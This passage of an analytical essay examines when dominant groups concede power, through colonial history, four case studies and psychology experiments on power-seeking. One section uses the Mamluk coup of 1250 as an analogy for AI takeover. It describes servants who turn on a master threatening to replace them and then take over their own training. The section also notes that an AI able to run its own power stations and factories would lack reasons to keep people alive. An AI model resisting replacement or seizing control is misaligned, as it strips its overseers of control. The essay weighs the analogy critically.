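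### Colonies that wanted labour and colonies that wanted land

The historian Patrick Wolfe drew a related distinction among colonies, most influentially in *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006). In some colonies, such as British India, a small number of Europeans depended on the labour of a large native population. In others, such as Australia, Europeans came to stay and wanted the land itself, so the people already living there were an obstacle.

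His most telling comparison is within the United States, where the same government and largely the same white population treated two subordinate populations in opposite ways. Slaveholders owned Black people and profited from their work, so the law expanded the number of people who counted as slaves or as Black. The child of an enslaved mother was a slave, whoever the father was, and many states eventually counted anyone with a Black ancestor as Black. Because settlers wanted Native Americans' land, the rules for Native status became narrower. Officials increasingly required a minimum fraction of Native ancestry, and descendants who fell below it lost their status and with it their claim to land.

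Wolfe regarded massacre as one of several methods settlers used to remove the native population as an owner of land. They also pushed people onto reservations, took children from their families to bring them up as whites, and broke up land that tribes had held in common. Esteban and colleagues think their model could be extended to Native Americans, with land as the resource, since the fewer Native Americans there were, the more land settlers could use. In their reading, the killing stopped once Native Americans had accepted, or been forced to accept, reservations that left them with very little.

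Both kinds of colony treated people cruelly. Enslavers in the United States killed and tortured people and separated families for two and a half centuries, and planters in the Caribbean worked people to death while they could buy others cheaply. The two kinds of colony differed in what the powerful did with the population as a whole, in the direction that dependence on labour predicts. But this is a historian's comparison of selected cases, and the colonies where settlers wanted land also differed in climate, disease and how many Europeans arrived.

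Rulers have also killed people whose labour they plainly needed. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, had no oil and little income apart from the rice the population grew for them. Execution, overwork and hunger under their rule killed some 1.5 to 2 million people out of about 8 million. In September 1942 the German army's commander in occupied Poland, Curt von Gienanth, complained that the SS was removing skilled Jewish workers from factories that supplied the war, and asked for a delay until others could replace them. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, refused to let the needs of war production delay the removals, and the deportations to the death camps continued.

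## Four histories of dominant groups: Caribbean planters, Taiwan, South Africa and Mamluk Egypt

One well-documented case can refute the claim that dominant groups never give up power, and can show how they come to do it. Four cases can't show how often this happens, so the statistical studies are a better guide to that. The four cases here have little in common. Parliament forced slave owners in the British Caribbean to give up their slaves. Taiwan's ruling party called elections that it expected to win, and South Africa's white government negotiated an end to its own rule. In Egypt, an army of slaves seized power and kept it for 267 years.

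The same questions apply to each case:

1. What did the dominant group want?
2. Did it need the subordinate population's work?
3. Could it still repress that population?
4. What guarantees did it get?
5. How did the population fare afterwards?

### Parliament and the planters

The planters of the British Caribbean wanted to keep their land and the people who worked it, whom the law treated as their property. Baker (2024), in *1833 Slavery Abolition Act*, writes that 700,000 people were still enslaved there when Britain's ban on the slave trade came into force in 1808. Abolitionists had not tried to end slavery itself, partly because a strong lobby of planters defended it in Parliament and partly because they expected conditions to improve without further laws. That expectation was reasonable, because a planter who cannot buy replacements has more reason to keep his workers alive and healthy.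 By 1823 the abolitionists had realised that conditions had not improved.

At Christmas 1831 about 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica rose against the planters. The colonial authorities crushed the revolt within weeks and executed more than 300 people, so the planters could still suppress a revolt. But they relied on British troops, and reports of the brutality alarmed the House of Commons, where some members called for immediate emancipation to prevent a civil war in the colonies.

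Meanwhile the Great Reform Act had abolished most of the "rotten boroughs", seats with very few voters in which planters had placed their allies. In the 1832 election, abolitionists asked candidates to pledge to support immediate emancipation, and more than 200 who had done so won seats. The Act was a concession to the English middle class, but it also weakened the planters, who were an ocean away and could influence it only through their lobby.

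The Slavery Abolition Act became law in August 1833 and took effect a year later. It gave slave owners £20 million in compensation, which Baker equates to 40 per cent of government spending in 1833, but gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. Children under six were freed at once, but everyone else became an "apprentice" who had to work for the former owner without pay. Tamby gives the term as six years for field workers and four for others, and calls the Act a compromise between abolitionist views and colonial property interests.

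Bennett and Dawkins treat apprenticeship as a second payment to the owners. The £20 million left a balance of £27 million, which 800,000 people in the Caribbean, Mauritius and the Cape had to work off. On those figures, the owners received about £25 in cash and nearly £34 in labour for each person. Apprenticeship ended early, in August 1838.

Historians disagree about why Parliament abolished the slave trade and later slavery. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the sugar colonies had become less valuable to Britain and that industrialists wanted cheaper sugar from elsewhere. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were still thriving when Britain abolished the slave trade, and that Britain acted against its economic interest because a mass movement demanded it. Other historians give more credit to the enslaved, whose revolts made slavery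 look dangerous as well as wrong.

Judging by the timing, the revolt and the campaign are the more likely reasons that abolition came in 1833 in particular. Economic decline may help explain why the planters' lobby lost, but the planters fought hard for slavery, so they must have thought it was still worth keeping.

Whichever reading is right, Parliament overruled the planters, who did not concede. We can therefore learn little from this case about rulers who answer to nobody, though it is good evidence that a dominant group's determination may not matter much if someone stronger disagrees.

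After emancipation, many freed people in Jamaica left the plantations to farm spare land for themselves. In crowded Barbados, most had to keep working for the planters. This difference fits Domar's theory that the powerful need force to hold workers only where land is plentiful. Planters in several colonies brought in indentured workers from India under contracts that made it a crime to leave. High property qualifications kept most Black Jamaicans from voting, and after a rebellion at Morant Bay in 1865 the governor's forces killed more than 400 people. Jamaica's assembly then voted to abolish itself and let London govern directly, apparently because its members would rather lose their power than risk sharing it with Black voters.

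### Why Taiwan's ruling party called elections

The Kuomintang (KMT), China's Nationalist Party, took over Taiwan in 1945. In 1947 its troops put down an uprising to keep the party in control, killing an estimated 18,000 to 28,000 people, according to a later official report. The KMT retreated to Taiwan in 1949 when it lost the Chinese civil war. In 1987 the same party lifted martial law, and it went on to hold free elections.

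The political scientists Dan Slater and Joseph Wong think it did so because it was strong. In *Conceding and Thriving*, Slater and Wong (2012) argue that a general who allows democracy has to leave office, but a ruling party can stand for election and win. A party that wants only to govern may therefore have no strong objection to democracy. Slater and Wong (2013) write in *The Strength to Concede* that such parties exist to continue ruling, "not necessarily to remain authoritarian".

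Slater and Wong's argument has three conditions. The party must have enough support and resources to expect to win a fair election. It must also receive a shock that signals its decline, such as a bad election result, an economic crisis, mass protests or the loss of a powerful ally. Finally, its leaders must decide that reform is the best way to keep governing. A party at the height of its power sees no need to change, and one that has already collapsed can't expect to win. Slater and Wong use the term "bittersweet spot" for the period when the party has begun to decline but is still well ahead.

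Taiwan fits the conditions well. Decades of rapid economic growth under the KMT had given the party a record to point to and produced a middle class wary of radical parties. Its factories, taxes and conscript army all depended on the Taiwanese majority, whom leaders from the mainland had governed since the 1940s. A series of shocks hit the KMT in the 1970s. Taiwan lost its seat at the United Nations in 1971, rioters burned down a police station in 1977 over alleged ballot tampering, and the United States moved its embassy to Beijing in 1979. The party's share of the vote began to slip in the early 1980s, even though it controlled the election rules.

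Opponents of the KMT founded the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) without permission in September 1986, and in October President Chiang Ching-kuo promised to end martial law. In elections at the end of the year, the DPP won 12 of the 73 open seats in the legislature and about 23 per cent of the total vote, as Time's *Taiwan a Different Way to Play Politics* reported, and the KMT's hold on power remained unshaken. Most of the other seats belonged to men who had been elected on the mainland in the 1940s and had not faced an election since, so the KMT could have lost every open seat and still had a majority. The party had given itself a stronger guarantee of keeping power than most rulers have when they loosen their control.

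Martial law ended in July 1987. The old members retired by the end of 1991, and the KMT won the first election for the whole legislature in 1992 with 53 per cent of the vote to the DPP's 31. Its candidate, Lee Teng-hui, won the first direct presidential election in 1996 with 54 per cent. The party lost the presidency in 2000, after a split, and won it back in 2008. The optimism about the party's chances that Slater and Wong attribute to its leadership was therefore accurate for about thirteen years.

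Others give the party much less credit. Taipei Times (2018) quotes the scholar Phillip Newell, who thought the KMT would not have chosen reform without pressure from intellectuals, the opposition and critics in the United States. A Taipei Times opinion piece (2025) says internal and external pressures forced the changes on Chiang late in his life, after he had continued his father's iron-fisted rule for years. Hsiao-ting Lin, a curator at the Hoover Institution, describes Chiang's reforms as an attempt to make the government legitimate at home and abroad.

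These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Slater and Wong also think a shock was necessary. In their account, pressure explains why the KMT acted when it did, and the party's strength explains why it chose elections over another massacre. The accounts disagree mainly about what would have happened if Chiang had refused. *The Democratization of Taiwan* (2022), from the podcast website Democracy Paradox, quotes Slater and Wong's claim that there was "no real threat to the party's political dominance", but adds that the party would have lost its popularity had it held on much longer, and neither claim can be checked.

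The theory is also rather flexible. Most parties that concede have some strength left and have had some bad news, so a researcher who knows the outcome can usually find a bittersweet spot. Slater and Wong's predictions from 2012 are a fairer test. They judged that Singapore's ruling party was then in the ideal position to concede and thrive, but that it might not see its mild losses in 2011 as a strong enough signal. Fourteen years later it still governs and has made no comparable concession. They thought Malaysia's ruling party had missed its best chance in 1998. It did not lose an election until 2018, so by refusing to reform it got twenty more years in office, compared with thirteen for the KMT, which did reform.

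The theory explains why a party would hold an election much better than it explains why the party would accept losing one. In 2000 the KMT handed over the presidency to a party whose founders it could have jailed fifteen years earlier. The KMT still controlled the legislature and could hope to regain the presidency. By then its own leaders and voters were mostly Taiwanese, so the winners were hardly foreigners to them.

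Taiwan's government counted more than 1,700 street demonstrations in the first year after martial law ended, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). In 1995, with competitive elections under way, it introduced national health insurance for the whole population. The economy was already booming, so democracy can't account for all the improvement in people's lives.

### The National Party's bargain

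South Africa's National Party is Slater and Wong's example of a party that waited too long. It had governed since 1948 on behalf of the white minority, who were about one in eight South Africans by 1990. In February of that year President F. W. de Klerk legalised the African National Congress (ANC) and released its leader, Nelson Mandela, from prison. Four years later the ANC won a free election and Mandela became president.

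De Klerk and the National Party hoped to keep a permanent share of power, with a veto over the majority, rather than give up all control of the country. They also wanted to protect white people's property, jobs and safety. White South Africans owned nearly all the large businesses and most of the farmland.

Those businesses and farms ran on Black labour. Apartheid's planners wanted Black people to be citizens of separate "homelands", and the government forcibly moved some 3.5 million people between 1960 and 1983, but the mines and factories still needed Black workers. Factories also came to need skilled workers, who were hard to replace. In 1979 the government legalised Black trade unions, partly in the hope of controlling them. When some 300,000 miners went on strike in 1987, the companies sacked about 50,000 and won the dispute. Dependence on Black labour gave the workers real bargaining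 power, but not enough to win every dispute or to bring down the government.

The state could also still repress its opponents. It detained tens of thousands of people under the emergency it declared in 1985 and extended in 1986, and its army remained much stronger than the ANC's guerrillas. The state might have lasted another decade, though with mounting losses.

Historians disagree about how much sanctions added to the cost of apartheid. In 1985 foreign banks refused to renew their short-term loans, and the government had to freeze repayments. The next year the US Congress imposed trade sanctions over President Reagan's veto. Some historians think the loss of foreign capital made apartheid unaffordable. Others point out that businesses found ways around the trade sanctions, that the economy had been slowing since the 1970s, and that the revolt in the townships frightened off investors before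 any government told them to leave.

The end of the Cold War changed what the National Party stood to lose. The party had long justified its rule as a defence against communism, and the ANC had Soviet backing and close ties to the South African Communist Party. In his speech of February 1990, de Klerk told Parliament that the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe had created an opportunity. An ANC government without a Soviet patron looked less likely to confiscate everything. Mandela still spoke of nationalising the mines when he left prison, but he had largely dropped the idea by 1992. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the elite now stood to lose less from democracy and more from repression, which may be why this is the only transition Treisman rated as "very probably" fitting their theory.

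White voters approved the negotiations in a referendum in March 1992, with 69 per cent in favour. Talks then broke down over the veto, and resumed after Joe Slovo, a leading communist, proposed that the ANC offer the other side temporary protections. The interim constitution of 1993 gave cabinet posts to any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly, and a deputy presidency to any party with at least 80. It also protected property, civil servants' jobs and pensions, and promised an amnesty for political crimes. The National Party won 20.4 per cent of the vote and 82 seats in April 1994, and de Klerk became a deputy president under Nelson Mandela, whom he had released from prison.

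The party never got its veto. It left the government in 1996 and dissolved within ten years, so Slater and Wong are right that it did not thrive. But their claim that such parties become "effectively obsolete from the moment of political opening" is too strong for a party that won a fifth of the vote. The white population did much better, keeping its property and most of its wealth.

Most Black South Africans gained the vote, legal equality and, over the following years, far better access to electricity, clean water and welfare payments. Income inequality remained among the highest in the world. Political violence killed about 14,000 people during the negotiations, from 1990 to 1994, mostly in fighting between supporters of the ANC and its rival party, Inkatha. Members of the security forces armed and trained some of the killers.

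### Slave soldiers who kept Egypt

Unlike the other three groups, the Mamluks began as slaves. Muslim rulers had used foreign slaves as soldiers since the ninth century, on the theory that a man without local relatives would be loyal to his owner. Traders brought boys, often Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and the ruler's officers converted them to Islam and trained them for years as cavalrymen. The ruler then freed them and paid them with revenue from land.

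In the 1240s Sultan al-Salih of the Ayyubid dynasty, who distrusted his relatives, bought about a thousand such boys and housed them on an island in the Nile. The regiment became the best in his army. He died in 1249 while fighting a French crusade, and his widow concealed his death until his son Turanshah could arrive. The regiment helped defeat the crusaders and capture their king. Turanshah then threatened to purge its senior officers and replace them with his own men. Members of the regiment murdered him in May 1250.

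The officers first ruled through the widow and then through an Ayyubid boy of about ten, before ruling openly. They wanted power at least partly to survive, since they had acted when Turanshah threatened them. Their later conduct is harder to explain by fear. Only men who had come to Egypt as slaves could join the ruling class, so the Mamluks kept buying boys and training them as their own successors.

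The Mamluks' sons were born free and were therefore excluded from the ruling class, at least in principle. *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt* (Blaydes, 2018) describes a ruling class cut off from the people it ruled. Its members preferred to speak Turkish, mostly married slave women from their own homelands, and set themselves apart by their dress and by riding horses. Ordinary Egyptians had no relative or neighbour in the government to appeal to.

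The Mamluks nevertheless depended on Egyptian peasants for nearly everything. A commander lived in Cairo, received the revenue of one to ten villages and sent agents to collect it. He kept about a third and spent the rest on his soldiers. The state ran courts, defended the country and maintained the largest canals. When people protested, often by attacking granaries, the Mamluks sometimes negotiated and sometimes sent in troops.

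Blaydes compares the regime as a whole, which would outlast its members, to Olson's stationary bandit. The comparison fails for the individual Mamluk, who had little reason to invest in his villages because he held them temporarily and could not leave them to his children.

The aftermath of the plague, which reached Egypt in 1347 and England in 1348, suggests that peasants could suffer when their rulers were united. *Thirty Years after Lopez, Miskimin, and Udovitch* (Borsch 2004) recounts how English landlords failed to hold down wages. Borsch's later book on the two countries finds that wages rose in England and fell in Egypt. One likely reason is that English lords competed for runaway peasants, while the Mamluks held the land as a group and enforced their claims together.

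The rule against sons eventually undid the regime. Mamluks wanted to provide for their children, so they bought state land, turned it into religious endowments and named their descendants as the paid administrators. Blaydes compared land surveys from 1376 and 1480 and found that the share of land paying for soldiers had fallen while the share in endowments had risen. The Mamluks never chose to give up power, but providing for their children in this way took away much of the land revenue that supported it. The state raised taxes to make up the loss, which provoked more unrest in the countryside. An Ottoman army conquered the weakened sultanate in 1517.

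### The Mamluks as a precedent for AI takeover

*al-Mamluk Takeover*, a comic essay with a serious argument, presents the coup of 1250 as a failure of *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The Ayyubids created servants to their own specifications and trained them to be loyal. Because the servants were good at their jobs, the Ayyubids gave them increasing responsibility, but made no plans for disloyalty. The servants overthrew a new master when he threatened to remove them. They later took over their own training, which the essay compares to AI systems copying and adapting themselves without human help.

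The essay is right that, to take power, the Mamluks only had to be the best soldiers available and act together during a crisis, and that an AI system might not need superintelligence to do the same. The essay is also right that loyalty at the start does not guarantee loyalty later.

But the Mamluks' training may not have failed. They served al-Salih, who had bought and freed them, until he died, and then killed his son, whom they barely knew and who meant to replace them. Training that makes soldiers loyal to one man can work perfectly and still leave his heir in danger. For AI, this would suggest a risk when control passes from one person or company to another, which is a narrower worry than the one the essay raises.

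The essay also describes only one coup. Slave armies were common in the Muslim world for most of a thousand years, and to know how risky they were, we would need to count the regiments that stayed loyal as well as those that rebelled. The Egyptian coup was not an isolated case, since Turkish guards had murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil in Iraq in 861, but two cases are too few to show how often such armies rebelled.

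The essay reaches a surprisingly positive conclusion, calling the episode "a civilizational upgrade". Cairo flourished under the Mamluks, who also turned back the Mongols in 1260. The essay also quotes the historian Ibn Khaldun, who thanked God for sending the Mamluks to rescue Islam. A Mamluk sultan had appointed him a judge in Cairo, and in the quoted passage he praises the defence of the faith but does not discuss whether peasants had enough to eat.

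A bigger problem with the happy ending is that the essay uses whichever group suits its point to stand for humanity. In the story of the takeover, that group is the Ayyubids, who made the servants and lost power to them. Turanshah ended up dead on the bank of the Nile, and his dynasty lost Egypt for good. In the story of what came next, it is the people of Cairo, who did fairly well. But they had not owned the Mamluks and had no power to lose in 1250. For them, one set of foreign soldiers replaced another as rent collectors. If humans lost control of AI systems, they would be in both positions at once, as former masters and as the ruled.

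The Mamluks also needed Egyptians alive to farm the land. They shared the Egyptians' religion, ate the same grain and could catch the same diseases. An AI system that could run its own power stations and factories would have none of these reasons to keep people alive, though it might have others.

The comparison works better for people who rule through AI. Blaydes and Chaney (2011), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, point out that European kings got their soldiers from local nobles, while sultans could import theirs. A sultan with a slave army had less need to bargain with the leading men of his own country, so they won fewer limits on his power. Blaydes and Chaney suggest that this may explain why Egypt had no equivalent of the Glorious Revolution of 1688–89, which made England's kings answer to Parliament. This explanation relies heavily on one difference between two regions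 that also differed in religion, law and geography. The mechanism is still plausible, and a ruler with an army of machines would have even less need to bargain than the sultan did, though he would also face the risk that his army might turn on him.

### Why three of the groups gave way

| | Caribbean planters | Kuomintang | National Party | Mamluks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it wanted | To keep its land and slaves | To keep governing | To protect white property and a share of power | Safety, wealth and provision for sons |
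| Needed the population's work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could still repress | Yes, with British troops | Yes | Yes, at a rising price | Yes, until the Ottomans came |
| Guarantees | £20 million and years of unpaid labour | Election rules it had written | Cabinet posts, property rights, jobs and amnesty | None, since it conceded nothing |
| How the population fared afterwards | Free, but poor and mostly voteless | Free, with growing prosperity | Equal in law, with great inequality | Heavy taxes and no say |

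All four groups tried to keep what they had, and all four could still put down a revolt when they gave way or fell. Those that lost power peacefully had something to soften the loss. In South Africa, guarantees addressed the commitment problem from the elite's side, because white voters had to believe that a majority government would leave their houses and pensions alone. The KMT in Taiwan didn't need such guarantees while it expected to win elections.

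How easily people could join the ruling group may also have mattered. The KMT had promoted Taiwanese members for years before it risked an election, and a Taiwanese president then led it to victory. The National Party admitted only white members until 1990, by which time few Black voters would consider supporting it. The Mamluks excluded even their own sons from their ranks. A group that admits the people it rules has less to fear from their votes, although with so few cases this pattern could easily be a coincidence.

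The Mamluks never shared power, yet they left most Egyptians alive and at work. The Kuomintang killed thousands of Taiwanese in 1947 but gave the next generation the vote. In both cases, predicting how the group would treat people from whether it would ever concede power, or the reverse, would have given the wrong answer.

Labour dependence is the only row of the table where every answer is a plain yes. This dependence restrained the rulers in different ways and sometimes made them crueller, but they all needed the people they ruled. These histories therefore contain no example of a dominant group that had no use for its population.

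## Psychological studies of people who want power more than others do

Psychologists can measure how much ordinary volunteers want power, put some of them in charge of a group, and test whether those who want power more treat the group's members worse.

Psychologists measure *dominance motivation*, which is how much a person wants to control others and hold authority over them. They ask volunteers how much they agree with statements like "I would enjoy having authority over people" and "I like to give orders and get things going". In *The essential tension between leadership and power*, Maner and Mead (2010) used this measure in five experiments on leaders who had to choose between their group's success and their own position.

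### Leaders who could lose their place

Jon Maner and Nicole Mead randomly assigned the volunteers, who expected to work on a group task, to one of three situations. Some became leaders for the whole session. They made the decisions, evaluated the other members at the end, and divided the payment for taking part as they saw fit. Others became leaders with the same powers, but were told that roles might change depending on how everyone performed. The rest worked in groups without a leader, with equal authority and equal pay.

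The experimenter then casually mentioned that one group member had taken part in earlier studies and was especially good at this task. That member could help the group but was also a threat to a leader who could lose the job.

In one experiment, a group had to build a puzzle, and its leader could make the expert the director, who gave instructions, or the builder, or the timer, who held a stopwatch. Leaders who were high in dominance motivation and could lose their position tended to make the expert the timer. In another experiment, too many people had supposedly turned up, and the leader had a say in who should go home. Such leaders tended to send the expert away and keep someone the experimenter had called rather inept. In a third, leaders held clues that would help the group, and these leaders kept most of the best clues to themselves.

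Only leaders who were high in dominance motivation and could lose their position did any of this.

Statisticians call this an *interaction*, because the effect of one thing depends on another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every leader holds back two clues out of ten, except for insecure leaders high in dominance motivation, who hold back six. If a share *u* of leaders are insecure, the average difference between leaders high and low in the trait is:

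(6 − 2) × *u* = 4*u*

When every leader is secure, the desire for power makes no difference. When half are insecure, the average difference is two clues, but that figure is wrong for every individual leader. So how much the desire matters on average depends on how often leaders have something to fear.

*Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016), a review of this research, contrasts the saying that absolute power corrupts with the finding that leaders in these experiments behaved worst when their power was least absolute.

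Leaders' behavior also depended on which kind of desire they had. The experiments measured *prestige motivation*, the wish for respect and admiration, with statements such as "I like to be admired for my achievements". Many people want both power and prestige (the correlations range from about 0.30 to 0.65), so the researchers separated the two desires statistically. Leaders high in prestige motivation gave the expert an influential job and shared the clues, even when they might lose their position. They also wanted high rank, but they could not win admiration by ruining the group's work.

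The bad behaviour also disappeared when the group was competing with a rival group. Leaders high in dominance motivation saw the expert as less of a threat and stopped sidelining them. In politics, the effect of rivalry might depend on whom the ruler counts as part of the group. A ruler at war may come to value a talented general but suspect a minority at home of siding with the enemy.

### Who gets hurt

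Insecure leaders sometimes keep a rival close instead of pushing them away. In three experiments reported in *On keeping your enemies close* (Mead and Maner, 2012), leaders high in dominance motivation sought out a group member who threatened their power. In one, leaders arranged the seats for themselves and a skilled partner. Maner and Case report that those high in dominance motivation sat about 5 inches from the partner if they could lose their position, compared with about 25 inches when nobody was in charge. The more they worried that the partner would outdo them, the closer they sat. In another, they chose to share a room with the skilled member, although the experimenters had told them the group would do better if people worked separately.

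Later experiments by Charleen Case and Maner let leaders hold a subordinate back in other ways. Leaders who strongly wanted power and whose positions were insecure limited how many messages a talented member could exchange with the others, or paired that member with someone whose personality was supposed to clash with theirs. They also assigned a difficult maths task to a gifted student of English literature and creative writing.

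The leaders let less skilled members talk freely and gave them suitable jobs, and in the earlier experiment the inept member kept a place that the expert lost. This resembles Stalin's purge of his army officers more than a landlord's treatment of his serfs. In these experiments, the desire to keep power endangered people who were strong enough to be rivals, whereas the inference from power to cruelty implies that the weak will suffer.

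We can learn much less about exploitation from these results. A secure leader had nothing to gain by giving the expert a stopwatch, so the experiments show that people high in dominance motivation don't sabotage others for no reason, but not that they would pass up a chance to profit at others' expense. *Cheating at the Top* comes closer to testing that. It finds that a dominant personality explains dishonesty more consistently than having power does, and that dominant people go after more than their share of personal advantages even when nobody is competing with them. It suggests that they may want power mainly for the resources and freedom it brings. If so, a secure leader would have one less reason to treat people badly but might still do it out of greed.

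A leader who bullies people for fear of a revolt may bring one about. *Banding together to avoid exploitation* (Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies with 1,246 participants. In the first, 352 Dutch students in 58 groups played the executive committee of an advertising firm whose head wanted a merger and needed their votes. Members could form alliances for or against the head. Across the three studies, followers were more likely to form alliances against dominant leaders. They trusted these leaders less, and gossip let them find out safely who else was unhappy.

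But Chen and colleagues (2021) found that dominant leaders sometimes benefit a group when they have the power to punish. The research was preregistered, meaning that the researchers had committed to their plan in advance.

### Wanting some groups to rank above others

A person can want their own group to rank above others without wanting to be in charge. *Social dominance orientation* is a preference for hierarchy between groups. The psychologists Felicia Pratto, Jim Sidanius and their co-authors introduced a measure of it in 1994. People who score high on it tend to agree that "some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups" and that to get ahead "it is sometimes necessary to step on other groups", and to disagree that "group equality should be our ideal".

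Pratto and her colleagues found almost no correlation between a preference for hierarchy among social groups and scores on questionnaires about personal dominance. A clerk who would hate to manage anyone can still think that immigrants should have lower status than people born in the country.

Social dominance orientation is a fairly good predictor of harsh attitudes. Its correlation with prejudice against weaker groups is often around 0.5, which would account for about a quarter of the variation in prejudice (0.5² = 0.25). Its correlations with support for particular policies, such as harsher criminal punishments or less help for the poor, tend to be weaker. Some of the correlation with prejudice is close to circular, since people who call certain groups inferior will probably also express prejudice against them in the same questionnaire.

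In a 2008 experiment, Lotte Thomsen, Eva Green and Sidanius asked Americans and Swiss whether they would support the persecution of immigrants, and varied whether the immigrants were adopting the local culture. People high in social dominance orientation were more hostile to immigrants who were fitting in. Thomsen and her co-authors reasoned that newcomers who blend in blur the line between the higher group and the lower one. If so, the hostility was a response to a threat to the group's rank rather than to the individual's job.

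Prejudice might also come first and lead people to favour hierarchy. Nour Kteily, Sidanius and Shana Levin examined this in 2011 using two surveys of American university students, taken four years apart. Social dominance orientation in the first survey predicted prejudice in the second, even after the researchers accounted for each student's initial prejudice. They found much less evidence of an effect in the other direction. This is better evidence than a single survey would give, though something else, such as a student's friends, could have influenced both attitudes.

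Having power can also produce a preference for hierarchy. Serge Guimond and his co-authors reported in 2003 that French law students near the end of their degree scored higher on this preference than those at the beginning, while psychology students showed no such rise. People given a powerful position in an experiment also scored higher. So a ruler who believes in natural hierarchy may have sought power because of that belief, or may have adopted it after gaining power.

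### Paying for the right to decide

Economists have asked whether people want power over others for its own sake, and not just as a means to something else. In *Who wants Power?*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) studied this question with 1,800 people in six countries.

Each participant first decided how to divide points between two strangers. One option gave each stranger 2,000. The other gave 3,000 to the first stranger and a smaller amount to the second, and a computer adjusted the smaller amount over ten rounds until the participant had no preference between the options. Someone who cares only about the total has no preference when the second stranger gets 1,000, because both options then add up to 4,000. Someone who also cares about equality needs the second stranger to get more than 1,000 before the options seem equally good.

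The participant then faced the same two options, with two new strangers, and could pay to make the choice herself instead of leaving it to someone else. Since she had no preference between the options, she had no reason to pay unless she valued choosing for its own sake. Nobody would know she had made the choice, so she could not win admiration for it.

Francisco Gomez-Martinez and Holger Herz found such a point of indifference for 1,514 people. Of these, 41.4 per cent would pay to decide, giving up 8.2 per cent of their money on average. Another 39.8 per cent would pay nothing, and the remaining 18.8 per cent would pay to avoid deciding.

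People who would pay more for power put less weight on equality and more on the total number of points given out, which isn't clearly worse treatment. Giving one stranger 3,000 points and the other 1,100 is less equal than giving them 2,000 each, but it hands out 100 more points, and the participant keeps none of them. The political results are more worrying. Those who valued power more were more likely to think rule by a strong leader or the army is a good way to govern a country, and they scored higher on social dominance orientation. This suggests a wish for personal power and a preference for group hierarchy may overlap more than the 1994 questionnaires implied.

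Pikulina and Tergiman (2019), in *Preferences for Power*, found that a substantial share of people accept lower pay in exchange for power over what others earn. How much they valued that power depended partly on how much discretion they had.

Many people who hold on to authority may just want others to leave them alone. *Decision Rights*, by Neri and Rommeswinkel, reports an experiment that separately measured people's motives for valuing the right to decide. Most participants valued it because they disliked other people interfering in their affairs, not because they enjoyed power. Their motive is close to that of Hobbes's man who seeks more power only to protect what he has.

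People who want to keep power over someone do not necessarily want to abuse it. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the result. When researchers let players trade places, those who held the power to divide the money wanted more for giving it up than others would pay to get it. The more generous players consistently showed this reluctance.

The evidence on how power-seekers divide money is mixed. *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game* cites earlier work in which people with a strong power motive shared less money with other players. In its own experiment, arousing the motive could make people more generous, depending on whether somebody was watching.

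### Power in leaders' speeches

The psychologist David Winter estimates US presidents' motives from what they say, because presidents rarely take part in laboratory studies. He has coded every president's inaugural address for three motives: power, achievement, and affiliation (the need to connect with others), according to the University of Michigan's *Political psychologist analyzes what makes Bill and Bob run* (2007). Coders look for *power imagery*, such as forceful actions, attempts to control or persuade people, and unsolicited advice.

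Winter found more power imagery before wars. *War Motives*, a summary of his results, covers British sovereigns' speeches from 1603 to 1988 and nine pairs of crises in which one ended in war and the other peacefully. The crises that led to war had more power imagery, and the peaceful ones had more talk of affiliation. Across 24 studies comparing documents from more and less intense conflicts, power imagery was about half a standard deviation higher in the more intense ones. The link between affiliation and intensity was weak and could be due to chance.

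In *The Motivational Basis of Concessions and Compromise*, Carrie Langner and Winter coded documents that governments sent each other in four crises, two of which ended in war. Documents with more power imagery contained fewer concessions. They found the same pattern among volunteers who wrote replies to a diplomatic letter. But these concessions were to rival governments, and a leader who refuses to concede to a foreign government may treat his own subjects well or badly.

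It is doubtful that the imagery measures a leader's character. *War Motives* gives the combined score for each pair of governments in two famous crises, with affiliation subtracted from power:

| Crisis | Early score | Late score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Germany, July 1914 | −8.33 | 3.33 | War |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1962 | 10.67 | −10.50 | Peace |

Kennedy and Khrushchev were in charge throughout the Cuban Missile Crisis, and their desire for power can't have collapsed within a couple of weeks, so the drop in the score must mostly reflect how the crisis was going. Inference's *Prophesying War*, a review of Winter's book, calls his findings "a series of obvious conclusions", and the criticism has some merit. Leaders preparing to fight will talk about force, so their language may result from the decision to fight rather than cause it.

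Threat plays a large role in Winter's own account. *A Motivational-Perceptual Model of the Conflict Escalation Process* describes a loop in which one country expresses a desire for power, and the other exaggerates that desire, feels threatened, and responds in kind. Winter (2003), in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, found signs of this in 1914. British and German newspapers and diplomats added power imagery when they reported the other side's statements and toned it down when they reported their own side's, so each country looked more dangerous to the other than its own words justified.

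Winter's measure may also capture a different desire from the one Maner's captures. *The implicit power motive predicts decisions in line with perceived instrumentality* compared a power motive inferred from people's imagery with one reported on a questionnaire, and found practically no correlation (−0.039) among 53 people. Maner's questionnaire is also open to question, because scales with names like "dominance", "leadership" and "assertiveness" may all measure the same thing, as *Whither dominance?* points out. Some people who score high on dominance motivation may simply like organising things.

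### From a student laboratory to a state

The participants who acted as leaders in Maner and Mead's experiments worked for small payments or course credit, and about the worst they could do to anyone was send them home early. They had much less to lose, and much less power to harm others, than a general who could lose his life in a coup and can have his rivals shot.

Research on power has also replicated poorly. Many studies ask people to remember a time when they had authority, or show them words about power, instead of giving them any authority. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* used such methods in three preregistered studies, and in two of them the methods did not make people feel noticeably more or less powerful. Replication is a wider problem in the social and behavioural sciences, where only about 55 per cent of 274 published claims held up when researchers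 retested them.

The failures do not count directly against Maner's experiments, in which leaders thought they had real authority over other people. But there are other reasons for caution. Maner and Case describe 14 experiments, from four papers, on how leaders treat skilled subordinates, and they report the predicted pattern in all of them. Psychologists usually aim for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. At that rate, 14 experiments in a row would succeed only about 4 per cent of the time:

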